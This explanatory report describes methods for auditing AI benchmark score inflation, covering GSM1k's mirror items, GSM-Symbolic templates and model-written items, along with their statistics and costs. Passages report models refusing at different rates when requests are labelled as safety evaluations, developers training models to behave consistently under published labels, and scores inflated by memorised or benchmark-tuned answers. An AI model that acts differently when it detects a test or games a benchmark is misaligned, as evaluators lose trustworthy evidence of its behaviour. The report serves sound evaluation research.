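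Even paraphrases can shift behavior. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens. They asked about each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times and estimated the amount at which a model was indifferent, which should be about 10 for a risk-neutral model. They then changed things that shouldn't matter, including the order of the options, the response format, and whether the eleven amounts appeared together or in separate conversations. They also tried 37 rewordings and 31 versions with an extra sentence, such as a remark that a financial advisor would review the answer.

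Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 shifted by at most 0.2 tokens. Claude Opus 5 shifted by about 0.4 tokens with the response format, by 0.9 across rewordings (leaving out the most variable fifth), and by almost 1.5 when the amounts appeared separately instead of together. The paper describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but its figures measure spread, so larger numbers mean less stability. If an audit form changed the presentation in this way, Opus 5 could show a sizable gap without any tuning, and results from the other three models would not help predict its size.

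Those three may not be as stable on other tests. Every version came from one base question, and Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they are more likely to calculate the expected value. Deciding whether to refuse a request involves no such calculation. The researchers also distinguish irrelevant details from ones that could reasonably alter a choice, such as whether the winnings go to the user or to the model. An audit form should keep the second kind fixed.

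The specification also has to fix whether the prompt presents a request as a test or as real use. Burnat and Davidson presented the same requests as part of an internal safety evaluation, as messages from a live user, or as standalone requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused about 20 percentage points less often under the evaluation label than under the live-user label. OLMo-3-Instruct refused about 4 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance. Because a developer could train a model to behave consistently under published labels, Burnat and Davidson recommend varying the wording and refreshing it over time. In an audit, both forms should use the same set of wordings.

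The results also depended on the judge. Burnat and Davidson's first judge, a general-purpose language model, classified responses by whether they helped with a harmful task. Their second, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, flagged unsafe content, which sometimes included refusals that named the dangerous topic. For one model, the two judges agreed less often than chance would predict, and most differences between model families lost statistical significance under the second judge. The scoring rule in a behavioral test's specification therefore has to include the judge model, its version and its exact instructions.

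## Having experts write mirror items

The simplest way to follow a specification is to pay people to write the new items. A *mirror item* is a new item that matches one particular official item in topic, skill, answer format and approximate difficulty, but has different content. The main example of human writers mirroring an AI benchmark is GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI built in 2024 to check whether language models' scores on a popular arithmetic test were inflated.

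### The procedure

An auditor who has a specification can work through seven steps:

1. Draw official items at random from each combination of topic and skill, and check that they are sound.
2. Brief the writers. They see the official item and a list of features to keep or change, but not how any AI system did on it. Someone who knows that the audited system solved an item might write a harder mirror without meaning to.
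3. Have the writers produce one mirror for each official item, with a full solution.
4. Have other people solve each mirror blind, meaning without seeing the writer's answer.
5. Have reviewers investigate every case where the two answers differ, and check all the mirrors against the specification.
6. Discard faulty mirrors and replace each one with a new mirror of the same official item, so that the mix of topics doesn't drift.
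7. Compare the complete new form with the official one, using people and AI systems whose scores are free of inflation.

Pairing the items also makes the estimate of the score gap more precise, because a system that fails an official item is more likely to fail its mirror too, so some of the random variation cancels out. In the earlier example of a system that scores 85% and 77% on two forms of 200 items each, the 95% interval around the 8-point gap would narrow to about 2 to 14 points if the results on paired items correlated at 0.4.

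### How Scale AI built GSM1k

GSM1k imitates GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe matching the set as a whole, not item by item. They controlled difficulty mainly through the number of steps in the solution. For example, "A baker sells 12 loaves at $4 each and spends $10 on flour. How much does she have left?" takes two steps, a multiplication and a subtraction. GSM8k's solutions tag each calculation, so a program can count the steps.

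A writer who was asked for a four-step problem saw three GSM8k problems with about four steps, then wrote a new one. Scale AI based the mix of step counts it requested on the mix in GSM8k. Zhang and colleagues call the number of steps only a rough estimate of difficulty, because GSM8k's solutions aren't formatted consistently and a problem with more steps isn't always harder.

Writers could not use chatbots, paraphrase the examples, or use the same setting twice, and answers had to be positive whole numbers. According to *Math*, Scale AI's page about the leaderboard based on GSM1k, the company screened 44 writers, including school mathematics teachers, and finished in three weeks.

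The writers produced 2,108 problems. After a first review, other annotators solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and Scale AI dropped every problem on which the two answers differed, which left 1,419. A quality audit reduced these to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than those in GSM8k, and language models do worse with large numbers, so Zhang and colleagues discarded another 170 to match GSM8k's answer sizes, which left 1,205.

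The blind solve removed a third of the drafts, probably including some sound ones. It also drops a sound problem when the second solver makes a mistake, which is more likely on hard problems. If half the drafts are easy and half are hard, and solvers get 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, 60% of the surviving problems will be easy. Step 5 therefore sends disagreements to a reviewer instead of discarding the items automatically.

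### How good were the equivalence checks?

Zhang and colleagues checked whether people could tell the two sets apart, whether people solved both at the same speed, and whether two old models did equally well on both.

For the comparison by eye, 19 crowdworkers looked at sets of five problems, four from GSM8k and one new one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for picking out the new one. They were right in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, and guessing would give 20%. The 95% confidence interval is about 19.5% to 24.2%, or somewhat wider if the workers differed in skill. If workers recognized some of the new problems with certainty and guessed on the rest, they recognized about 2% of the new problems, and probably no more than about 5%.

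GSM8k and GSM1k look very similar, but problems that look alike can still differ in difficulty. Two problems about buying groceries might use the same words and numbers, while only one requires working backwards from the total. People can also miss patterns that a program would find. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes checking whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart using features unrelated to memorization. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that the matching worked.

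The timed test measures difficulty more directly. Fourteen crowdworkers solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, with an average of 4.07 problems solved from GSM8k (standard deviation 0.93) and 4.36 from GSM1k (standard deviation 1.11). Zhang and colleagues conclude that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8k, or slightly easier, and that difficulty therefore probably can't explain large drops in models' scores.

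Fourteen people are too few to support that conclusion. If the results came from two independent groups, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.5 to +1.05 problems. At the low end, people would solve about 12% fewer of the new problems than of the old ones. Scale AI's page gives the number of solvers as 20, which would narrow the interval only a little. Getting it down to 0.2 problems either way, or about 5% of the average, would take about 200 people per form. (Comparing each person's two results could reduce that number, if the same people took both forms.)

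For the last check, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on data from before 2021, and found little difference between each model's scores on the two sets. The largest version of GPT-2 scored 0.9% on GSM8k and 0.7% on GSM1k, or about 8 of GSM1k's 1,205 problems. If the new problems were harder by half a unit on the Rasch model's ability scale, enough to cut a score of 50% to 38%, we would expect GPT-2 to solve 6 or 7 of them instead of about 11. Chance could easily hide that difference, which is less than half a percentage point.

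Scores near zero can also falsely suggest that the forms differ in difficulty. Pythia-12b, an open model whose training data predates GSM8k's wide circulation, scored 4.9% on GSM8k and 3.0% on GSM1k with one of Zhang and colleagues' two prompts. Under the Rasch model, that drop implies that the new problems are harder by about half a unit. But with the same prompt, Llama 2 70B, a mid-range model, went from 57.2% to 58.5%, whereas a half-unit increase in difficulty would have lowered its score by about 12 points. Llama 2's result is much stronger evidence about the forms, provided that its GSM8k score wasn't inflated.

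### What the scores showed

Zhang and colleagues tested about 60 models, which newer ones have since replaced. The first version of their paper reported that scores dropped by up to 13 points from GSM8k to GSM1k, and the final version reports up to 8. Scores dropped consistently for models in the Phi and Mistral families, but little or not at all for the frontier models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

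The gaps below are in percentage points and were measured with two prompts. The standard prompt includes five worked examples from GSM8k's training problems, and the alternative uses other examples and a different answer format.

| Model | Gap, standard prompt | Gap, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6.2 | 2.3 |
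| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | −3.1 | 6.4 |

DeepSeek's model scored 18.7% on GSM8k with the standard prompt but 76.0% with the alternative prompt. The automatic grader marks a correct answer wrong if it is in an unexpected format, so the lower score probably reflects formatting more than arithmetic. Even with fixed items and identical conditions for both forms, a gap between their scores can be misleading if it is measured with a single prompt.

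Compared with the three checks, these results are better evidence that GSM1k wasn't much harder than GSM8k. With the standard prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo both scored about 75% on GSM8k, but on GSM1k Llama dropped 6.2 points and GPT-3.5 only 0.9. If GSM1k were 6 points harder for every system at that level, both scores would have dropped by about that much. The difference suggests that Llama's GSM8k score was inflated by about 5 points more than GPT-3.5's, although chance could account for nearly all of that.

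This still doesn't show that Llama memorized anything. *Excess Separability* points out that a gap could also come from imperfect matching or from tuning to GSM8k's style. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, concludes that the study doesn't separate contamination from other explanations.

To look for memorization, Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8k's test problems. Models that gave this text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper also labels this figure r², which would mean a correlation of 0.6, but the reported p-value of 0.03 fits the weaker one better.)

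Some models did not fit this pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but gave the test problems a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about GSM8k's solutions leaked into Math-Shepherd through the separate model that scored its reasoning during training. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though they gave the test problems a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data. Developers can also inflate a score without training on the test, for example by collecting similar problems to train on or by keeping the version of a model that does best on GSM8k.

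Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the frontier models' small gaps. The models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they saw the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company kept only its largest model's data clean. If they are right, a small gap is evidence that a model's score isn't inflated, but not that its training data was free of the original problems.

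Scale AI kept GSM1k private at first and held back a few extra problems in case the main set leaked while the company was testing models through their developers' servers. It promised to release everything by the end of 2025, or sooner if three open models of different lineages reached 95%. The problems are now in Scale AI's public *gsm1k* repository, whose files apparently date from 2025. Developers can train on the problems, so GSM1k can no longer serve as a clean audit form for new models.

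Other researchers have found similar drops with the same problems. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the SDAR-Chat models score 2 to 7% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The paper assumes that GSM1k can't appear in any existing training data. That is no longer safe to assume, but exposure to GSM1k would make the drop smaller.

Evidence from other rebuilt tests is harder to interpret. MMLU-CF is a rebuilt version of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, with strict measures against contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that models score lower on it than on MMLU and rank differently. The lower scores could mean that the new test is harder. The changed rankings are more informative, but they could also occur because the two tests measure different things.

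### When the official items are faulty

If a careful team writes good mirror items for a bad benchmark, the two forms will differ because one is better made. SWE-bench Verified shows how large this problem can be. It has 500 programming tasks, each taken from a real bug report, and uses hidden tests to grade a model's fixes. Three expert engineers checked every task before the benchmark was released in 2024.

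OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so an engineer who fixes the bug but picks another name fails.

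OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, audited that too, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reports an earlier independent audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

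Faults like the missing function name make the official form harder than a clean audit form, and this difference hides inflation. Suppose 30 of 200 official tasks have a secret requirement, and all 200 mirrors are fair. A system that can solve 80% of fair tasks scores 80% on the audit form. Without inflation, it scores 68% on the official form, because it fails all 30 faulty tasks. If it learned the 30 secret requirements in training, it scores 83%. Its official score is then inflated by 15 points but is only 3 points above its audit score.

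Removing the faulty tasks and their mirrors makes the remaining comparison fair, but in this example it also removes all the inflation, leaving a score of 80% on both forms. Analyzing the faulty tasks separately is better, because passing a task with an unstated requirement is itself a sign of exposure. OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the task didn't specify but that appears in the software's later release notes.

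Some faults have the opposite effect. The hidden tests for some SWE-bench Pro tasks are so lenient that incomplete fixes pass. A clean mirror of such a task is harder, so even systems with no inflation will score lower on the audit form. An auditor won't find these faults by reviewing only the items that models fail, as was done in the audit of SWE-bench Verified. Choosing items by their results also introduces selection bias because the results are noisy, so it is safer for reviewers to check every sampled item without seeing any results.

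When a test has a fixed answer key, statistics can help find errors in it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for questions on which stronger models were *less* likely to agree with the key. A language model that weighed several strong models' opinions judged the key wrong on 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions. Some errors came from GSM8k and had passed unchanged into later benchmarks. One model agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, which suggests contamination or tuning to the benchmark.

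### Costs and small pools of experts

Scale AI paid its annotators $20 to $25 an hour and about $180,000 in total, including pay for checking and for the comparison experiments. That comes to about $150, or 6 to 7.5 hours of paid work, for each of the 1,205 problems it kept. If specialists charged $150 an hour and needed the same time per item, 200 items would cost about $200,000. They would probably need more time, because an item about a laboratory procedure or a software exploit takes longer to write and check than a grade-school math problem.

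Checking items can be a large job by itself. For SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks, 1,430 reviews in total. OpenAI recommends using tasks that experts write privately, but describes this approach as resource-intensive.

For tests of dangerous capabilities, such as skill at working with lethal viruses, finding enough qualified people may be harder than paying them. The writers, blind solvers and reviewers should be different people, and none should work for the developer. Some available experts may have written the official items or know them well, which makes them poor choices for writing new ones or comparing the two forms. Every extra person who sees the items also raises the risk of a leak.

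With ten experts, four might write, two review and four solve. If two solvers take the official form and two take the audit form, and their results vary as much as those of GSM1k's solvers, the measured difference between the forms is uncertain by about half the average score in either direction. The auditor can do better by giving each solver the official item from half of the pairs and the mirror from the other half, then swapping the halves for the next solver. Differences in skill between solvers then largely cancel, and nobody sees both items of a pair. But with only four solvers, one person's unusual background can still make a mirror look much easier or harder than it is.

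## Generating items from templates

An expert who has written one good item can often turn it into a template for generating hundreds more. Educational testers call this *automatic item generation*, and they adopted it because computerized exams use up items quickly. *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013) cites estimates that a 40-item computerized exam given twice a year needs a bank of at least 2,000 items, and that each expert-written item costs $1,500 to $2,500. A bank of 2,000 items would therefore cost $3 million to $5 million.

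### Building a template

In Gierl and Lai's method, a specialist turns an existing item into an *item template* by marking the parts that can change as slots. The specialist then lists the values that can fill each slot and the rules for combining them, and a program fills the slots. Their example is a medical exam question about hernias, with slots such as the patient's age, sex, pain and test results. The slots depend on one another because the symptoms have to fit the diagnosis.

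Gierl, Zhou and Alves, in *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering*, distinguish *radicals*, deep features that change an item's difficulty, from *incidentals*, surface features that don't. A parallel form needs versions that differ only in incidentals. But calling a feature incidental is a guess until someone tests it, and *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (2026) defines incidentals as features that are only *assumed* not to matter. Radicals are also hard to identify. In an experiment described in *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* (2022), students followed fixed rules to make 648 picture puzzles, and the features meant to control difficulty explained only about 40% of it for human test-takers.

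Suppose the official form contains this item: "A shop rents out a kiln for $15 a day plus a fee of $20. Omar pays $95 in total. How many days does the rental last?" The template is:

"A shop rents out a [object] for $[rate] a day plus a fee of $[fee]. [Name] pays $[total] in total. How many days does the rental last?"

The program picks the number of days, the rate and the fee, then calculates the total from them, because filling every slot at random would leave most versions without a whole-number answer. Two more constraints keep the total below $100 and rule out the official answer, 5, so that a system can't succeed by repeating it.

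| | Name | Object | Rate | Fee | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official item | Omar | kiln | 15 | 20 | 95 | 5 |
| Version 1 | Lena | tent | 12 | 18 | 90 | 6 |
| Version 2 | Tomás | kayak | 14 | 25 | 81 | 4 |
| Version 3 | Priya | projector | 17 | 31 | 82 | 3 |

Making the first day free would be a radical, because it adds a step. The name and object are probably incidentals. The numbers are harder to classify. All four items need one subtraction and one division, but dividing 51 by 17 is more awkward than dividing 75 by 15.

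### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known templated AI benchmark is built from GSM8K, the set of school word problems that Scale AI's writers imitated by hand. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. This gave them 50 test sets, each with one version of every problem. (Benchmarks rebuilt in this way are also known as functional variants. Srivastava and colleagues made one from MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, in the same year.)

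The researchers checked that the original values satisfied each template's constraints and produced the original answer. They read ten versions of every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models solved.

GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models, all since replaced by newer ones. For 21 of them, the score on the original 100 problems was in the upper part of the range of scores on the 50 new sets. Scores also varied between the new sets, with a gap of about 15 points between Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores.

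| Model | Original problems (%) | Average of 50 new sets (%) | Standard deviation across sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 3.4 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 1.6 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen GSM8K problems in training. They also hypothesized that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. The second claim made the paper famous, but an auditor only needs to know whether the drops in score are real and whether they occur because the models saw the original problems in training.

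### How much of the drop was real?

Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared it with the 50 new scores. For Phi-3.5-mini, the average of the 50 sets has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the 5.9-point drop looks very large. But the original problems are also just one set of 100, so chance affects their score too. Treated as a 51st set, the original score is 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which is suggestive but could be chance. Generating more versions doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the 100 original answers. Templating 400 official problems instead of 100 would halve that uncertainty.

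Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, made a similar objection and found that the differences were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem should solve every version of it, so luck should have almost no effect on their score.

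That is a reasonable standard for perfect understanding, but a poor one for measuring inflation. If Phi-3.5-mini had an independent 82.1% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The actual standard deviation is 3.4, so the scores vary no more between sets than ordinary sampling would produce.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models with a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Eight models showed a significant change, far more than the one or so that chance would produce in 20 tests, though one of the eight, Phi-3.5-mini, is a borderline case. The other 12 models may also have real drops that 100 original problems are too few to reveal.

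Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. Adjusting for number size made the change insignificant for four of the eight models. The drop for one small model, Phi-2, disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

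This confounding is hard to avoid. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, the original scores were much closer to the middle of the new scores. But a system that memorized an answer can still give it when only the names change, so the auditor has to change the numbers too.

*RE-IMAGINE* (2025) reports that every model it tested scored lower on average on altered GSM8K problems. Some of the alterations change the calculation, so part of the drop comes from added difficulty. Długosz and colleagues tested no frontier model and no model above 30 billion parameters. In the original study, the strongest models' scores changed little, but they were so close to the ceiling that they could not have been inflated much.

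### 5,000 versions are not 5,000 items

GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 questions, but a system that can't solve one version of a template will probably fail many of the others. The usual correction is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total number of questions, m is the number of versions per template and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results on two versions of the same template. If ρ is 0, every version counts as a new item. If ρ is 1, extra versions add nothing. The table shows what this means for 100 templates with 50 versions each and a system that scores 80%.

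| ρ | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | ±1.1 points |
| 0.1 | 847 | ±2.7 points |
| 0.2 | 463 | ±3.6 points |
| 0.5 | 196 | ±5.6 points |
| 1 | 100 | ±7.8 points |

The published results allow a rough estimate of ρ. Every set contains the same 100 templates, so differences between sets come only from variation *within* templates. For Phi-3.5-mini, the variance between sets is about 78% of what independent questions would produce. The remaining 22% reflects differences between templates, so ρ is about 0.22. The same calculation gives about 0.5 for o1-mini and between 0.2 and 0.6 for most other models.

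With ρ at 0.5, five versions of each of 100 templates are worth 167 independent items, and fifty versions of each are worth 196. The total stays below 200 however many versions are added. If the 5,000 questions were spread over 1,000 templates instead, they would be worth 1,667 independent items. Money is therefore better spent on more templates than on more versions.

These margins apply to a claim about the whole kind of problem the templates represent. If the auditor only compares official items with new versions of the same items, differences between templates largely cancel, as they do with mirror items. Either way, the analysis should treat the template as the unit. Długosz and colleagues did this by resampling whole templates, with all their versions, when calculating their intervals.

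### Versions that are equal for people but not for AI systems

*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) tested whether language models that recognize a statement as true also recognize it when it is reworded without changing its meaning. Thomas and Thomas took 103 theorems from a library of computer-checked mathematics and had GPT-4o restate each one in up to eight ways, for instance by swapping the sides of a comparison (√x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x) or replacing "prime" with its definition. Nine models then judged whether each statement was true.

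For the main comparison, the researchers used 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in the original wording, and left out restatements that had failed a quality check. DeepSeek V3 misjudged at least one restatement for 4.7% of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 41.9%. Most of these failures recurred when the researchers sampled eight answers per item, so they weren't just random variation between runs.

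The models also differed in which rewordings they failed most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the restatements that reversed a comparison, while GPT-4o failed none. When a definition replaced a term, GPT-4o failed 10% and Sonnet 6%. The groups are small, and 16.7% may be only 4 failures out of 24. But if these differences are real, an auditor can't fully correct for new wording by subtracting a reference system's gap, because the same rewording can be incidental for one system and radical for another.

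The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 also got restatements wrong, for 10% and 18.4% of the theorems they knew, though they were the most consistent models on a separate set of harder theorems. The effect of changing a problem can also depend on its language. MGSM-Pro, a benchmark described by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, has five versions of each problem in nine languages. Changing the digits caused large drops in performance in many of the languages with little training data.

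The headline percentages overstate the effect on a test score. One failure in about six restatements is enough to count against a theorem, but accuracy on the individual statements was 87% to 97%. The measure can also record only losses, because it starts from theorems that the models got right. An auditor should also count the items that a system fails in the official wording but passes in the new one.

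Some of the apparent inconsistency came from bad items. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 restatements that reworded logical connectives and found that 7 were wrong. For example, it is true that a number divides *b* + *c* if it divides both *b* and *c*. Replacing "if" with "exactly when" makes the statement false, because it then also claims the reverse. The number 2 divides 3 + 5 but divides neither 3 nor 5. A model that correctly rejects the restatement is marked wrong. Removing the 7 bad items cut the failure rate for this kind of restatement from 22% to about 11%.

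To find faulty restatements, one study flagged any that at least six of nine models failed after passing the original, which caught all seven. In the MathCheck benchmark, a similar rule found 4 faulty restatements in 129 groups of questions, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second to fourth among the four models tested. The method can miss an error that leaves the answer unchanged.

The bigger danger in an audit is that automatically deleting flagged items could delete the evidence of inflation. If most systems memorized an official item, they will pass it and fail the new version, which is the pattern the rule flags as an error. A person should check each flagged item without knowing which systems failed it.

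### Calibrating a whole family

Psychometricians *calibrate* the family of versions that a template produces by estimating the family's average difficulty and how much individual versions vary around it. If these estimates are precise enough, psychometricians can use new versions without trying them out first. Trying out every version on enough examinees to measure its difficulty would cancel much of the saving from using a template.

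A family's average difficulty predicts the difficulty of a whole form better than that of a single item. Suppose difficulty varies within each family with a standard deviation of 0.4 units on the Rasch model's scale. One version could easily be half a unit harder than its family's average, which would lower a mid-range system's chance of answering correctly by about 12 percentage points. But on a form with one version from each of 100 families, the average difficulty would have a standard error of only 0.04 units, or about 1 percentage point in a mid-range system's expected score.

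Averaging doesn't remove a consistent difference between the official items and their versions, such as official items nearly always using rounder numbers. To measure the difference, the auditor can give reference examinees each official item and several of its versions. If systems that never saw the official items also do better on them than on the versions, the template's constraints need tightening.

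### What a templated form can detect

A templated form is good at exposing memorized answers. A system that learned "5" for the kiln problem without learning how to solve it will fail all three versions in the table.

Changing only the wording is much less effective. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 13B on reworded GSM8K test problems, and its score on the originals rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. Training on the originals raised it to 100%. If training on the originals raises scores on reworded problems just as easily, a reworded audit form would miss most of the inflation and show a clear drop only for systems that depended on the exact wording.

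Testing with templates also fails to detect whether a system was tuned to that type of item. A developer can write similar templates, generate a million versions and train a system to subtract the fee and divide by the rate. The system will then solve every version of the kiln problem, even if it can't solve a rental problem with a different structure. Yang and colleagues found a milder case within GSM8K, where a training problem and a test problem about family members' ages differ only in their names and numbers.

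Fine-tuning on items generated from templates doesn't always work well. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 versions of 50 harder templates, its score on other templates of that kind rose only slightly. Still, they published the GSM-Symbolic templates, so any developer can now train on them. An auditor should keep new templates and the program that fills them secret.

Adding hand-written mirror items, which cover the same topics and skills but use different problem structures, can reveal some of what the templates miss. Suppose a system scores 90% on the official items, 84% on new versions of them and 76% on the mirrors, while reference systems at a similar level score about the same on all three. The drop from 90% to 84% suggests that the system memorized particular items, and the drop from 84% to 76% suggests that it learned the structure of the official problems better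 than the skill they were meant to test.

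## Having language models write items

Templates keep the structure of the official problems, and having experts write new problems by hand is expensive. A language model can write items with new structures for much less. The main risk is that its items suit that model and related ones better than they suit other systems, which would distort the score gap.

### From specification to finished items

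The auditor gives a model one part of the specification, such as "wireless connections, diagnose a fault", with a few example items, and asks for a new item. A second model checks the item, software removes near-duplicates, and people review the remaining items. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed version of this process, called FLAME, which produces multiple-choice questions from textbooks.

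In FLAME, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the solution before the question. For a personal finance item, it might start with three steps: 6% a year is 0.5% a month, a month's interest on $2,000 is $10, and the balance after a $110 payment is $1,900. It then writes a question that requires those steps. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the steps, the answer and the wrong options, which is easier than solving the question from scratch. When Claude finds a fault, Gemini repairs the item.

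FLAME produced 1,854 questions on machine learning and finance for $515, or 28 cents each. Checking them costs far more, since two experts spent about 24 minutes per question on a sample of 290. If specialists charge $150 an hour, having one expert check 200 generated items would cost about $12,000, whereas having experts write 200 items would cost about $200,000.

Experts found wrong answer keys for 3 of 100 randomly chosen machine-learning questions and none of 102 finance questions. Islam and colleagues call these error rates significantly better than those of GSM8K (5%) and MMLU (6.5%). The finance result supports that claim, but the machine-learning result does not, because 3 errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%.

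They also tested whether models had memorized the new questions. They hid one wrong option and asked a model to guess it from the question and the options before it. Nobody can work out the exact wording of a wrong option, so frequent success suggests that the model has seen the item. Three frontier models guessed the hidden option correctly far less often on FLAME than on three older benchmarks. The questions therefore seem new, even if the textbooks were in the training data.

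This test can't show whether the questions give an advantage to the model that wrote them. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote FLAME's questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, and both were among the 12 models that Islam and colleagues evaluated on FLAME.

### Familiarity bias

*Familiarity bias* occurs when items written by a model are easier for that model or its relatives than for other models of equal ability. It is an interaction between the item's writer and the examinee, which psychometricians would class as differential item functioning between model families. A model's high score on its own items isn't enough to show this bias, because the items may be easy for every model, or the model may do well on all items. For example, *MultivationBench* (2026) reports that models from the families that wrote some of its items scored 5.88 points higher overall than other models, but had no additional advantage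 on the model-written tasks.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, use a formula that allows for both explanations:

relative score = model's score / average score of reference models on the same items

bias = relative score on model-written items − relative score on human-written items

Suppose a model scores 72% on items it wrote and 55% on human-written items, while the reference models average 60% and 50%. Dividing the model's scores by these averages gives relative scores of 1.20 and 1.10, so its bias is 0.10. Most of the 17-point difference between its raw scores arises because the items it wrote are easier for the reference models too.

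Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write and take tests modeled on two human-written benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. The average bias towards a model's own items was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, these biases are about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

To find the causes, the researchers changed one thing at a time. They isolated the effect of each model's style by having it reword human-written questions. They isolated the effect of each model's choice of topics by having another model, o3-mini, reword and answer that model's questions in place of human experts. Finally, they kept the human-written questions but used each model's answers as the answer key.

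| Source of bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The model's style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Its choice of topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Its wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Total, measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three parts overlap, so they add up to more than the total. Wrong answer keys matter most because models repeat their mistakes. If a model calculates 12 for a problem whose answer is 15, it puts 12 in the key, later answers 12 and gets the point, while a system that answers 15 is marked wrong. An independent key removes this problem. The other two parts come to about 3 points in mathematics and 1 point in language understanding, if the reference models average 60%.

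Some models appeared to have a negative bias on every model's items. Yuan and colleagues traced this to contamination, which had inflated these models' scores on the human-written tests and made the new items look unfavorable to them by comparison. For a single model, the formula therefore combines the effect of familiarity with the effect of inflated scores. The average over all seven models avoids this problem because the same seven served as the reference models, so their relative scores average 1 on every test, contaminated or not.

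### Writing and grading

When test items have no answer key, a model can favor itself both in writing the items and in grading the answers. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages for which models have little training data, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated every text into English. Either an independent program or the model that had written the texts scored the translations.

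The measure of bias is a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means a model's own test favors it.

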